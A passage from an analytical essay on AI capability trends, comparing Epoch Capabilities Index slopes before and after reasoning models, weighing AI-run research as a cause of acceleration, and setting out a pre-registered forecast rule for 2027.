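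Epoch AI cautions that the speed-up may have been gradual, because on any single measure some smoothly accelerating curves fit about as well as the two lines. It also notes that the three measures with a break mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

The size of the jump in September 2024 depends on which models form the old trend. o1-mini scored 136.64 on the ECI, beating the record of 130.00 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had set twelve weeks earlier.

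| Models in the old trend | Rate | o1-mini's jump |
|---|---|---|
| Records from March 2023 to June 2024 | 3.0 points a year | about 2 years |
| All non-reasoning records to February 2025 | 6.4 points a year | about 10 months |

The second rate uses five models that came out after o1-mini, so nobody could have known it at the time. Including them more than halves the jump. They also may not belong in the old trend. Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and written-out reasoning all arrived over the same few months, and that its two groups don't divide cleanly. If some of the five benefited from the new methods, they make the old trend look too fast and the jump too small. The first rate is fairer as a simulated prediction, though only an approximate one, because the index came later.

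Others doubt that the recent growth will last. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data in February 2026 and concluded that growth had already passed its fastest point. They modelled base and reasoning abilities as two separate curves, each with its own rate of improvement. On that view, reasoning was a second wave that temporarily raised the total. METR objects that nobody can reliably estimate an S-curve's limit from its early part. Later results counted against Ge and colleagues' conclusion, as METR's measurements reached the top of its range by May.

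By Dosi and Nelson's definition, whether reasoning models count as a new paradigm depends more on how engineers work than on these slopes. The argument for a new paradigm is that developers began to improve models differently, by rewarding them for solving problems that a computer can check and letting them run for longer. But every reasoning model still starts from pretraining, which favours continuity. In Raschka's account, pretraining supplies knowledge and later training lets the model use it, which suggests that the new method adds to the old one rather than replacing it. The evidence that scores rose faster after 2024 is good whether or not this is a new paradigm, and the faster line is the one to extend for forecasting.

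### Research done by AI

The argument for a new lineage is stronger if AI systems begin to do the research that improves AI. The way the technology improves would then change, even if the models still worked on the same principle. When people do the research, progress depends on how many researchers a company employs and what ideas they have. If models do it, each improvement may speed up the next, and a trend line fitted to the years of human research would eventually be far too low.

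According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research. Twelve months at double speed would put Anthropic a year ahead of its earlier trend, and across the interval the lead would range from about four months to two years. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it.

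Conclusions about the trend have differed with the choice of models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models several times, using only public models, only the Opus family, or the largest family available at each date. With the largest available family, the data fit a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. The larger model size could explain the jump without any help from AI researchers. But dprkay also says METR's evidence rules out a jump with no change in slope.

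The other objection is that Anthropic may have sped up later than OpenAI. In the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's slope on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. The industry's best score did not speed up twice, because OpenAI held the lead after its acceleration and Anthropic caught up after a similar one. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's acceleration should not have the same cause as OpenAI's, large-scale reinforcement learning.

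Epoch AI's public scores give this some support. Anthropic's best score rose by about 12 points a year between Claude 2 in July 2023 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by about 22 a year from then until Fable 5. The industry record rose by about 15 points a year both in the first eleven months of reasoning models and in the six months before Fable 5. But two slopes oversimplify Anthropic's history. Its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gained 7.5 points in four months in early 2025, so some of the benefit of reasoning arrived well before the supposed break in September.

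If a late start in reinforcement learning is responsible, Anthropic's pace of progress should change once and then settle. If AI-run research is responsible, the pace should keep increasing, first inside companies and later in the models they release. Public records through the summer of 2026 show no second acceleration across the industry, but they would be slow to show one, since Anthropic's unreleased November model scores well above anything it has put on sale.

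For now, it makes sense to keep models in the same series whether humans or AI did the research behind them. An analyst can record AI's share of the research separately and use it to explain a change of pace. Starting a new series whenever AI does more of the research would reset the trend just as progress became surprising, and the jump people want to measure might no longer count as one.

### Claude Fable 5 against four trends

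Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026 and scored 162.48 on the ECI. Epoch AI's line for record-setting reasoning models stood at 161.95 that day and was rising by 14.2 points a year. Measured from the line's value on the same date, with no elapsed years to subtract, the model's lead is

$$D = \frac{162.48 - 161.95}{14.2} \approx 0.04 \text{ years}$$

or about two weeks. The line for non-reasoning models ends at 135.55 on 27 February 2025, with a slope of 6.4 points a year. Extending it by 1.28 years gives an expected score of 143.7, so against that trend

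$$D = \frac{162.48 - 143.7}{6.4} \approx 2.9 \text{ years}$$

The first calculation is flawed because Epoch AI included Fable 5 when it fitted the line. Fitting the line to only the twelve earlier records gives an expected score of 161.8 and a lead of 18 days. Measuring from the last record, as AI Impacts does, means starting from GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.71 in April. Fable 5 was about four weeks late by that method.

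| Trend | Expected rate | Fable 5's position |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning records, without Fable 5 | 14.0 points a year | 18 days ahead |
| Reasoning records, measured from GPT-5.5 Pro | 14.2 points a year | 4 weeks behind |
| Anthropic's models, measured from Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.3 points a year | 4 months ahead |
| Non-reasoning models, extended | 6.4 points a year | 2.9 years ahead |

The top two rows are consistent with each other, because Epoch AI's 90% interval for Fable 5's score is about three points either way, or nearly three months of progress at the current pace. The last row differs by far more than that, and the difference comes entirely from treating reasoning models as a departure from the trend rather than as the trend itself.

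Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so extending the old line to 2026 may seem artificial. One later model gives the extension weak support. GPT-5.5 Instant, a version meant for quick answers, scored 143.56 in May 2026, within half a point of the extended line. The support is weak because this is a single model, picked out because it lies close to the line.

None of the four figures comes near AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. If both lines continued unchanged, reasoning models would not be ten years ahead of the old trend until about 2032. A threshold that suits ship sizes and church spires is too high for a field in which half a year of progress is noticeable.

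### A statement dated 6 December 2026

A forecaster can settle most of these choices in writing now, before anyone knows what will happen in 2027. The ECI is a reasonable measure because an outside organisation publishes it and it covers many companies. The statement below follows the general procedure for fixing a lineage in advance.

| Item | What the forecaster commits to |
|---|---|
| Measure | The ECI, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 |
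| Period | Models released from 7 December 2026 to 31 December 2027 |
| What counts | Any publicly released general-purpose AI model that Epoch AI scores, whatever its method and whoever did the research |
| What does not | Unreleased models, people, and programs built for a single task |
| Starting record | The highest score of any model released by 6 December 2026 |
| Trend | 14.2 points a year, the slope of reasoning records from September 2024 to June 2026, with no refitting |
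| Jump | A new record at least six months ahead of that trend, measured from the previous record |
| Bend | At least five new records, with a fitted slope of 21.3 points a year or more |

Under the rule for a jump, a record set two months after the last one would have to beat it by about 9.5 points. The six-month threshold is partly a judgement, but past records show roughly how strict it is. The arrival of o1-mini would pass, since it was ten months ahead even on the more generous old trend. No record since then has been more than about two months ahead, and Claude Fable 5 would have fallen well short of the threshold.

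The rule for a bend requires a slope one and a half times the current one. It is included because AI could speed up a great deal through small steps, none of which counts as a jump. If AI-run research starts to speed up further AI research, the effect would probably appear in the public record first as a bend. A forecaster who expects that should give a probability now.

The statement still contains some hindsight. Starting the trend in September 2024 relies on knowing that reasoning models succeeded, and the index uses benchmarks that people chose partly because models were improving at them. But neither choice can depend on what happens in 2027. If Epoch AI changes its method, the forecaster should use the old one for as long as the data allow and then declare the test void, rather than look for a replacement that gives a preferred answer.

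To test the dispute over pretraining loss separately, OpenAI could compare its best model at the end of 2027 with the unreleased model of November 2026 on the same sample of code. The loss would fall by about another 0.18 at the pace since February, but by only about 0.02 at the pace of 2022 to 2025. A fall of more than 0.10 would be evidence of a lasting change of pace, and a smaller one would support gw's view that OpenAI was catching up. OpenAI would have to keep the sample out of its training data and publish the result even if it is disappointing.
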